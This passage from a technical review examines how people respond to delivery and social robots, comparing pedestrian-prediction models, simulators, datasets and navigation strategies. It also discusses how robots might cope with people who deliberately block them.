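Here x is the distance between the two, d is the distance at which their bodies would touch, A is the strength of the push and B sets how slowly it fades. The factor ψ makes the push weaker if it comes from the side or from behind.

Fitting these values to JRDB gave a strength of 2 for another pedestrian and 7.93 for the robot, with B at 0.89 and 0.99 metres respectively. With a metre between the two bodies, the robot's push is about 2.9 and the pedestrian's is 0.65, so the robot repels people more than four times as strongly.

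That ratio is probably too high for people in general. The researchers fitted the robot force using only people who were near the robot and changed their path because of it, so those who walked past normally had no effect on the estimate.

The same selection affects the model's test. For people who deviated near the robot, the average displacement error fell from 0.75 metres when the model treated the robot as another pedestrian to 0.59 metres when it used a separate robot force. These people were selected because they turned away, so a stronger push was bound to fit their paths better. If JRDB has only 28 such paths, as the later count suggests, the result is also based on very few people.

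The PeRoI paper tested this model again, along with a new one called NeuRoSFM, in which neural networks learn each force from data. The table gives average displacement errors in metres.

| Model | ETH (no robot) | JRDB | PeRoI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social force model | 0.616 | 0.412 | 1.118 |
| Social Robot Force Model | 0.616 | 0.336 | 1.117 |
| NeuRoSFM | 0.474 | 0.217 | 0.744 |

The errors on PeRoI are larger partly because its paths average 139 frames, compared with 18 in ETH. The models can still be compared within each dataset.

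The hand-written robot force reduced the error by 18 per cent on JRDB but by only a millimetre on PeRoI. Most PeRoI paths had no robot nearby, which lowers the average benefit. If the test covered every PeRoI path, a millimetre overall would mean about 6 millimetres on the paths with a robot, which is still tiny compared with an error of more than a metre. The 2024 force came from JRDB, so it may have suited the people there but not those in Bonn.

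NeuRoSFM's error was 33 per cent lower than the social force model's on PeRoI. It was also 23 per cent lower on ETH, where there is no robot, so most of the gain probably comes from learning how people walk towards goals, around each other and in groups. Training on PeRoI may also have helped it on that dataset. Comparing versions with and without the robot force would show how much that force contributes, but the table has only one result for NeuRoSFM.

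The model also takes the direction of each person's goal as an input, and represents curiosity by temporarily making the robot that person's goal. A robot on a pavement would have to guess where people were going and which of them would come over to look.

In another test, Agrawal and colleagues added PeRoI to the training data of a different predictor. Its average error on ETH and UCY fell from 0.20 to 0.17 metres. Those scenes contain no robots, and 83 per cent of PeRoI's paths were recorded without one, so the improvement mainly shows that more footage of pedestrians makes predictions of their paths more accurate.

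### What simulated people do

With so few recordings of robots, engineers rely heavily on simulation, where the simplest rule for simulated people is to ignore the robot. SocNavBench, a simulator described in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), replays recorded pedestrians from the ETH and UCY datasets. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) puts a robot into the same kind of footage and lets it drive until it reaches its goal or freezes.

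Replay is a strict test of collision avoidance because the robot has to do all the avoiding. But nobody in the footage waits for the robot, so replay can't reproduce the standoff. The robot may also freeze in front of a gap that real people would have widened. Nakamura and colleagues add that when a predictor takes the robot's plan as an input, testing it on replayed data can lead engineers to overestimate the robot's influence on others.

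Some simulators have people avoid the robot as they avoid each other. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018) tested a "visible" setting, in which simulated people helped avoid collisions with the robot, and an "invisible" setting, in which they ignored it. A robot following ORCA, whose central assumption is that others will help avoid collisions, had a high success rate in the visible setting, but that assumption was false in the invisible one.

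Simulated people can also give way too readily. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) cites earlier work in which everyone in a simulated crowd followed ORCA, a collision-avoidance algorithm. An agent that avoided nobody was safer in that crowd than one that also followed ORCA, because the others yielded so readily. A robot trained by trial and error in such a crowd could learn to drive straight at people.

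*Simulators for Mobile Social Robots* (2022) reported that no simulator modelled how people change their behaviour around an unfamiliar robot. The Social Robot Force Model partly does this. Its simulator runs each scene twice, once with the robot's force on people and once without it, and measures how far apart the two sets of paths are. The 2024 study used this measure to train a robot to disturb people as little as possible. The robot caused the least deviation in four of five scenes, but two rival methods did better when people closed in from all sides. The robot repels everyone in the simulator, so it never has to deal with people who approach or block it.

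### Simulated people in a hurry

*PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether the best way for a robot to navigate depends on who is around it. The study kept the physical encounters the same and changed only how people responded.

The simulated people were based on 600 fictional profiles, with details such as patience, trust in technology and time pressure. For each profile, the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash chose whether the person would continue, slow down, stop, yield, pass or take a detour in each of eight encounters with a robot. It also rated preferences such as how much clearance the person wanted. A fixed formula turned these answers into seven settings for a simulated pedestrian, including a preferred speed of 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second and a clearance of 0.3 to 1.2 metres.

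The researchers compared three robots. One adjusted its path only when a conflict was imminent, one pulled aside early and waited, and one followed ORCA. They also ran every encounter without a robot to measure how much each robot delayed the pedestrians.

For the main comparison, they took 202 profiles of people under little or moderate time pressure, gave each person a deadline without changing anything else, and asked the language model the same questions again. They then looked for reversals, where one robot did better than another before the change and worse after it. Rankings by the robot's travel time reversed in 8.6 per cent of comparisons, and rankings by average pedestrian delay reversed in 22.4 per cent. When people were in a hurry, the robot that pulled aside early delayed them more, while the other two delayed them less.

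Part of the gap between 8.6 and 22.4 per cent may come from the size of the differences between the robots, because close rankings reverse more easily. Across all the encounters, the three robots' average travel times ranged from 22.9 to 28.4 seconds, but the average delays they caused only from 0.65 to 1.25 seconds. The study treated two delays as tied only if they were within 0.02 seconds of each other, so some reversals may be too small for any pedestrian to notice.

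The pattern also held with another language model and, in a smaller test, with a different model of how pedestrians move. But the reversal rate for pedestrian delay in that smaller test was 35.2 per cent with the new movement model and 10.5 per cent with the original, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

These simulated pedestrians are based on a language model's answers, and the researchers chose the formula that turned those answers into movement without fitting it to real paths. Tan and colleagues warn against reading the results as an estimate of how deadlines affect real people. The study does show that a ranking of robots can depend on assumptions about the crowd, which is a good reason not to trust a ranking from a single simulated population.

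### Human-trained predictors on real robots

Poddar and colleagues used S-GAN, a predictor trained on the ETH recordings, to steer a robot in a laboratory space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. In cooperative trials, three people and the robot moved between the corners. In aggressive trials, one person walked straight ahead and left the robot to do all the avoiding. In distracted trials, one person set off across the room and then quickly turned back. The researchers measured the average displacement error, in metres, of S-GAN and of a predictor that assumes everyone keeps their course and speed.

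| Predictor | Cooperative | Aggressive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-GAN, 20 guesses | 0.257 | 0.276 | 0.345 |
| S-GAN, one guess | 0.357 | 0.393 | 0.504 |
| Constant course and speed | 0.389 | 0.334 | 0.462 |

Poddar and colleagues conclude that S-GAN's accuracy carried over to the robot. This holds when S-GAN makes 20 guesses, but the paper's graphs use only the closest guess, and the table probably does too. When each predictor made only one guess, S-GAN was slightly better than the simple predictor when people cooperated and worse when they didn't. One would expect this from a model that had learned cooperation from human crowds, but the differences are modest and come from only 10 or 20 trials each.

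Better predictions didn't clearly make the robot safer or faster. One possible reason is that S-GAN predicts the robot's path together with everyone else's. When the planner chose a different path for the robot, the predictions for the people around it may no longer have applied. The prediction errors were also large for such a small room.

In *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE*, Liu and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) took two predictors trained on ETH and UCY and, without retraining them, tested them on people recorded by a mobile robot on a campus in Linz. They included the robot's path in the same input as the pedestrians' paths. Both predictors had an average error of 0.45 metres on the benchmark scenes, compared with 0.98 and 1.01 metres on the robot's recordings.

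Much of the twofold difference in error could have causes other than people walking differently around robots. The robot recorded shorter tracks than the fixed cameras did, its measurements were noisier, and it lost sight of people who walked behind others. Even across the benchmark scenes, none of which had a robot, one predictor's errors ranged from 0.30 to 0.74 metres.

To separate these causes, researchers could mount the same sensors on a trolley and have a person push it along the robot's routes. If the errors were just as large, the sensors and the site would probably explain them. If they were much smaller, people's responses to the robot would probably explain the difference.

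## Ways to prepare a robot for how people treat robots

Engineers can prepare a robot for these differences without knowing exactly what causes them. They can change how the robot moves, so that people respond to it more as they would to a person, or change how its software predicts people will behave. Researchers have tested both approaches much more often around people who cooperate with the robot or ignore it than around people who want to get in its way.

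### Moving like a person

In the gymnasium, walkers gave up their lead less often to a robot that made room for them. Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a socially acceptable collision avoidance for a mobile robot*, tried a similar approach in a shopping mall. Their robot had a humanoid torso on a wheeled base, stood 1.2 metres tall and normally moved at 0.7 metres per second. They wanted it to avoid people the way people avoided it, so they first measured how people did that.

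Fourteen volunteers each walked towards the robot nine times, starting 18 metres away, while it drove straight at them, and they knew it would not turn aside. The researchers fitted a version of the social force model, which treats avoidance as a push, to the volunteers' paths. The robot's push had a strength of 0.62 and faded over 1.07 metres, compared with 1.13 and 0.71 metres for another pedestrian. At about a metre, the relevant distance in a head-on meeting, the push is about 0.24 for the robot and 0.28 for a pedestrian, so the volunteers avoided the robot much as people avoid each other.

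Agrawal and colleagues later used JRDB to estimate a much stronger push, but only from people who had turned away from the robot. The mall robot was also slow and about the size of a person, which may have made it easier to treat like a person.

It couldn't copy people's paths exactly, because it accelerated slowly and couldn't step sideways. To compensate, Shiomi and colleagues made its avoidance force 1.5 times as strong and 1.5 times as far-reaching. They compared this robot with one that looked for the most efficient collision-free path, assuming everyone would keep their course and speed. Twenty-five people each met both versions in a corridor. The robot with the pedestrian model began to turn about 8 metres before the meeting, and people felt less obstructed by it. With the other version, neither the person nor the robot had turned after eight seconds, and the person then did most of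 the avoiding.

For the field test, the robot drove back and forth along a busy stretch of the mall for two hours with each method. Two coders watched the videos and judged an encounter unsafe if somebody suddenly changed speed or direction, for example by jumping aside. They found 6 unsafe encounters out of 168 with the efficient method and none out of 160 with the pedestrian model. The robot had no collisions with the efficient method, but it sometimes turned so late that it startled people.

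If every encounter were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Families and couples walk together, though, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. None of the 160 encounters was unsafe, but the true rate of unsafe encounters could still be almost 2 per cent. Nobody counted how often people in the same corridor jumped aside for each other.

The test also can't show that people were calmer because the robot moved like a person. In the corridor trial the robot did most of the avoiding, whereas two people share it almost equally. People may have been calmer simply because the robot turned early. *Look Further* (2026) describes a delivery robot that changes lane well before it meets someone in a residential hallway. When 42 participants compared this with other ways of moving, no approach was significantly better than the others at blind corners,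 where people come into view late.

The pedestrian model leaves out people who walk up to the robot on purpose. Shiomi and colleagues argue that these people are unlikely to behave dangerously, because they have obviously seen the robot. They may be unlikely to collide with it, but if it moves away whenever they approach, they can keep it from reaching its destination.

### Recording people around robots

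A model can learn how people respond to robots only from recordings that include a robot, but those responses depend on how the robot moved. Shiomi and colleagues needed to know how people avoid a robot before they could program it to avoid them, but its avoidance would change how people responded. They suggested running the robot in the mall with its first settings and refitting the model to the behavior of people around it. Each new model would then describe responses to the previous version of the robot.

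When a person operates the robot, their steering also distorts the recordings. Suppose a robot meets 100 people, 30 of whom are looking at their phones. The operator steers around those 30 and drives straight at the other 70, of whom 63 step aside. Judging by the recordings, 90 per cent of people make way for a robot that keeps coming, but if only 3 of the 30 phone users would have done so, the true figure is 66 per cent. A model that receives only positions and speeds can't correct this, because the recordings don't include the operator's reason for steering around someone.

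An escort can change how people behave even without touching the controls. People may make room for the employee walking behind the robot, and few will kick a robot while its owner is watching. A model fitted to escorted runs would probably underestimate how often people probe or obstruct the robot when it is alone.

In *SACSoN*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023) collected a dataset called HuRoN with robots built on the base of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The robots drove around five offices and recorded more than 4,000 interactions. Software did most of the steering, and a remote operator took over when a robot couldn't free itself after a collision.

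| Dataset | What steered the robot | Hours recorded |
|---|---|---|
| JRDB | A person | 1.1 |
| SCAND | A person | 8.7 |
| THÖR | A script | 1.0 |
| HuRoN | A learned policy | 75 |

For half of the dataset, the policy drew the robot towards people as it headed for its goal, because a robot that keeps away records few close encounters. A predictor trained on this half had a mean squared error of 0.0084, compared with 0.0099 for one trained on the other half. But if people in these recordings stepped away because the robot came unusually close, the predictor might overestimate how much people avoid a robot that keeps its distance. Including the robot's planned path as an input should reduce this error, since the predictor can then distinguish a close approach from a distant one.

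Newer datasets cover a wider range of robots and people. *Bi3* (2026) includes two robots and two cultures, and *ACME* (2026) spans several cultures and robot bodies. Shiomi and colleagues warn that their settings might not suit other robots or countries, so this variety is useful. In *Bi3*, though, the robots used one kind of controller with different prediction models, so people were responding to variants of a single policy. It would help if a robot sometimes chose at random between slowing early and holding its course a little longer, when both are safe. Engineers could then compare how similar people respond to each.

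Recordings of people without a robot can be enough for training if the robot doesn't rely on people to make room for it. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) describes a policy trained on replayed pedestrians, who never reacted to the robot. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a real robot. A policy trained with simulated people who did react succeeded in 15, and a planner that ignored pedestrians' speed succeeded in 8. The gap between 19 and 15 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that training without reactions did any harm. A robot trained this way is prepared for people who don't cooperate, but it may wait for someone who would gladly have made room.

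### Disturbing people as little as possible

Hirose and colleagues used their recordings to train a robot to change people's paths as little as possible. The objective compares two predictions of where a person will walk, one if the robot carries out its plan and one if it stops where it is. The penalty is

J = (1/N) Σ |h_stop − h_plan|²

Here h_stop and h_plan are the person's predicted positions at each of the next N = 8 steps. The predictor receives the past paths of the person and the robot, along with the robot's planned path. To estimate the baseline, the researchers replace the planned path with zeros, which means the robot stays put.

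The penalty is 0.16 if the robot's plan would move the person 0.4 metres off the baseline path at every step, and 0.04 if the shift is 0.2 metres. A separate term penalises the robot for coming within 0.7 metres of someone, and others reward it for reaching its goal without a collision.

The baseline is therefore a stationary robot. The researchers chose it for simplicity and say the method could be extended to use an absent robot instead. The choice matters because even a parked robot can affect people, and about a quarter of passers-by in Bonn turned away from one. This term doesn't penalize a robot for stopping in a doorway and making people squeeze past, because the robot is also in the doorway in the baseline.

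The researchers tested three policies on a real robot, with 15 runs each over distances of 13 to 38 metres.

| | No terms for people | Both terms, ordinary recordings | Both terms, close-encounter recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Collisions with objects | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Time in personal space | 85.2 s | 84.9 s | 57.6 s |

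The full system did best on every measure, but the policy that hit people 20 times had no terms for people, so it was a weak comparison. The researchers had also asked pedestrians in these runs to walk around the robot. In a separate test, 17 people tried all three policies without knowing which was running, and they rated the full system highest on all four questions. About 80 per cent of the participants in that test were students.

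This objective doesn't handle people who approach on purpose, and it could even help them. Suppose a child stands in front of the robot and copies its movements, staying still when it does and stepping left when it turns left. A predictor that had learned this would count the child's step as a disturbance caused by the robot, so the least disturbing plan would be to stay put. The objective also favours moving towards the goal, which counteracts this, but it doesn't account for the child blocking the robot. Hirose and colleagues acknowledge that their policy learns only simple interactions, such as giving way.

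Giving way readily isn't always safer. In simulations by Tan and colleagues, the robot that pulled aside early and waited collided with pedestrians most often, in 5.4 per cent of runs. It also ran out of time in 13.0 per cent of runs, compared with 7.0 and 3.1 per cent for the other two robots.

### Working out who will make way

In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot can count on people to cooperate. Eighty people, two at a time, built towers from coloured blocks at tables around a small workspace while a robot moved among them. The robot used five ways of predicting their movements, including one that assumed everyone would share the work of avoiding collisions. People often didn't return the robot's cooperation, and the model that assumed cooperation did no better than simpler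 ones. Gains in the robot's efficiency often made people less efficient and less comfortable.

A robot could instead work out during each encounter who is making room for it. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) first train a cautious policy in simulated crowds that ignore the robot, then train an adjustment to that policy in crowds that avoid the robot. A separate model uses each person's recent movements to estimate the probability that they are reacting to the robot. The higher the estimates for the people nearby, the more of the adjustment the robot applies.

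The robot gives the most weight to people who are close and straight ahead. Each person's weight is (1 − d/R) cos(ψ/2), where d is their distance, R is the robot's sensing range and ψ is the angle between them and the robot's heading. For example, if R is 5 metres, a person 1 metre straight ahead has a weight of 0.8, and a person 4 metres away, directly to one side, has a weight of 0.14. If the first has a 10 per cent chance of reacting and the second a 90 per cent chance, the weighted average is 22 per cent, so the robot applies 22 per cent of the adjustment. A simple average would have given 50 per cent and made the robot much bolder towards the person in front of it.

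Assuming that people will cooperate is risky. In the simulations, a policy trained only among people who avoided the robot collided in 0.8 per cent of runs in such crowds, but in 40.5 per cent when people ignored it. In crowds with equal numbers of both, the adaptive robot collided in 3.9 per cent of runs and the cautious one in 1.4 per cent. The adaptive robot's paths were shorter, at 13.6 metres compared with 16.6, but few operators would accept almost three times as many collisions on a pavement to save 3 metres of travel.

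Judging real people is harder. Santjoko and colleagues tested their estimator on PeRoI's recordings of the moving Go1. They counted people labelled as avoiding the robot as reactive and people labelled as neutral as non-reactive. The estimator's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for the two groups, was 73.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. About 28 in every 100 of these people avoided the robot. If the estimator was equally accurate for both groups, it would classify about 20 of those 28 as reactive, along with about 19 of the other 72. Almost half of the people it classified as reactive would then not avoid the robot. PeRoI's labels are also uncertain because they don't account for changes of speed.

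On a real robot, the adaptive policy reached its goal in all 30 trials with virtual pedestrians, compared with 23 for the policy that assumed cooperation. But the researchers told the robot which pedestrians would react, so these trials tested only how it adjusted its behavior to that information. They have not yet tested the robot using its own estimates of who will react.

The system recognises only two kinds of people, reactive people, whose movements take account of the robot, and people whose movements don't. A person who deliberately blocks the robot is also taking account of it. If the estimator labelled that person as reactive, the robot would become bolder when it should back off or call for help. Nobody has tested this, because the simulated people either avoided the robot or ignored it.

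To use a third category, the robot would need more evidence than a single copied sidestep, since two polite people often step the same way by accident. Suppose 1 person in 100 who meets the robot wants to block it. A blocker copies its sidestep 90 per cent of the time, and anyone else does so by accident 20 per cent of the time. After one copied step, the chance that the person is blocking is only 4 per cent. It rises to 17 per cent after two, 48 per cent after three and 81 per cent after four. By then the robot has lost several seconds, and it still needs a useful way to respond.

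### Signalling and pressing ahead

A robot can help people predict what it will do, as well as predicting what they will do. Goyal and colleagues counted a hallway encounter as settled once the predicted gap between the person and the robot rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there, and they measured how long before the closest point this happened. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

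| Robot's strategy | Settled early by, attentive people | Settled early by, distracted people | Robot's share of avoiding, attentive people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces the emerging passing side | 1.63 s | 2.35 s | 23% |
| Signals the side the person seems less likely to take | 1.16 s | 1.78 s | 19% |
| Signals a random side | 1.22 s | not tested | 18% |
| No signal | 0.28 s | 0.81 s | 14% |
| Signals its destination | 0.08 s | not tested | 9% |

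When the robot signalled a random side, encounters were settled almost a second earlier than when it didn't signal, even though it often went to the less usual side of the hallway. Choosing early therefore seems to help even when people expect the other side. The two groups contained different people, and the distracted group walked more slowly, so the strategies are best compared within each column. Even with the best strategy, people did more than three quarters of the avoiding.

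These volunteers were in their early twenties on average, and all of them could walk around the robot. A signal made by movement doesn't help someone who can't see it, and anyone who wants to block the robot can use it to work out which way to step.

Speech can reach people who aren't looking. In a preliminary trial described in *Enabling Socially Competent navigation through incorporating HRI* (2019), a robot asked two people standing in a hallway to let it pass. One moved, but the other stayed until the first asked them to move too. Neither seems to have been blocking the robot on purpose.

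A more assertive robot might keep people from learning to expect that it will always give way. That expectation makes going first worthwhile in the yielding game. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes a game in which a computer-controlled player was yielding, neutral or aggressive. In a conflict, the yielding version usually braked to a stop and the aggressive one accelerated to go first. The researchers mixed the three partly so that participants wouldn't adapt to one kind of opponent. A delivery robot could vary its behaviour too, but a person who guessed wrong could get hurt, which can't happen in the game.

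A robot on a pavement may gain little by being assertive. Suppose it passes 1,000 people a day, and 100 of them step in front of it and delay it by 3 seconds each. It loses five minutes a day, and would save two and a half minutes of that if pressing ahead persuaded half of those people to wait. But if one passer-by in 500 can't see the robot or can't step aside quickly, it would also press ahead towards two such people every day.

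A robot could move forward slowly enough to avoid injuring anyone directly. At 0.3 metres per second, it would stop within about 8 centimetres of starting to brake, even if it braked no harder than the mall robot's gentle limit of 0.6 metres per second squared. But an older person may fall while hurrying out of its way, and a small child may not understand what it is about to do. The coders in the mall counted this kind of sudden movement as unsafe even when nobody collided with the robot.

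Ideally, a robot would be assertive only towards people who were taking advantage of it, but it would have to recognise them, and a crude rule like the Osaka escape planner's height limit wouldn't be enough. Tan and colleagues included 45 simulated people with mobility needs and suggest that robots should impose fewer slowdowns and detours on them, but their simulation didn't represent wheelchairs or walking aids. If a robot wrongly pressed ahead towards someone with a walking frame, it could cause a fall, which is worse than losing a few seconds by wrongly giving way to a teenager.

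Backing up or going around may be more considerate than waiting or pressing ahead when a robot meets someone like the guide-dog user who ended up in a standoff with a Starship robot.

### Remedies tried against deliberate obstruction

Singamaneni and colleagues list four properties of a socially aware robot and say research has mostly neglected the one that involves resolving conflicts. Even tests with "uncooperative" people seldom include anyone who wants to stop the robot. In *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025), "uncooperative" people are simulated people who behave as if the robot weren't there. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) mixes such people with cooperative ones. Unlike someone who ignores the robot and is out of its way after a few steps, a person who is blocking it moves when it moves.

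In some demonstrations with real robots, a person briefly and deliberately gets in the robot's way. In *GA-TEB* (2024), a fast-moving pedestrian intentionally blocks the robot's path, and the robot changes its plan. In *NavG* (2025), a pedestrian stops on purpose, and the robot halts and tries to reverse because it no longer has room to pass behind them. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) describes an outdoor gym where people often blocked a robot, which turned aside to make room for them. None of these examples shows what happens if the person follows the robot and blocks it again.

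Only the Osaka researchers appear to have tested a remedy for persistent obstruction on members of the public who hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. They tested their escape planner this way, but tried the anger displays only in a laboratory. Human-like movement, SACSoN's objective, online inference and motion signals haven't been tested in a comparable way. Abusive encounters in the mall also lasted far longer than the meetings researchers used to evaluate these methods.

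A robot also needs free space to escape into. *CoopUQ* (2026) reports 48 trials with two small robots in four everyday settings, and warns that a robot may hit a nearby wall when pedestrians surround it and take up the free space. A group of children could surround a robot in the same way, so an escape planner would have to move the robot away before they did.
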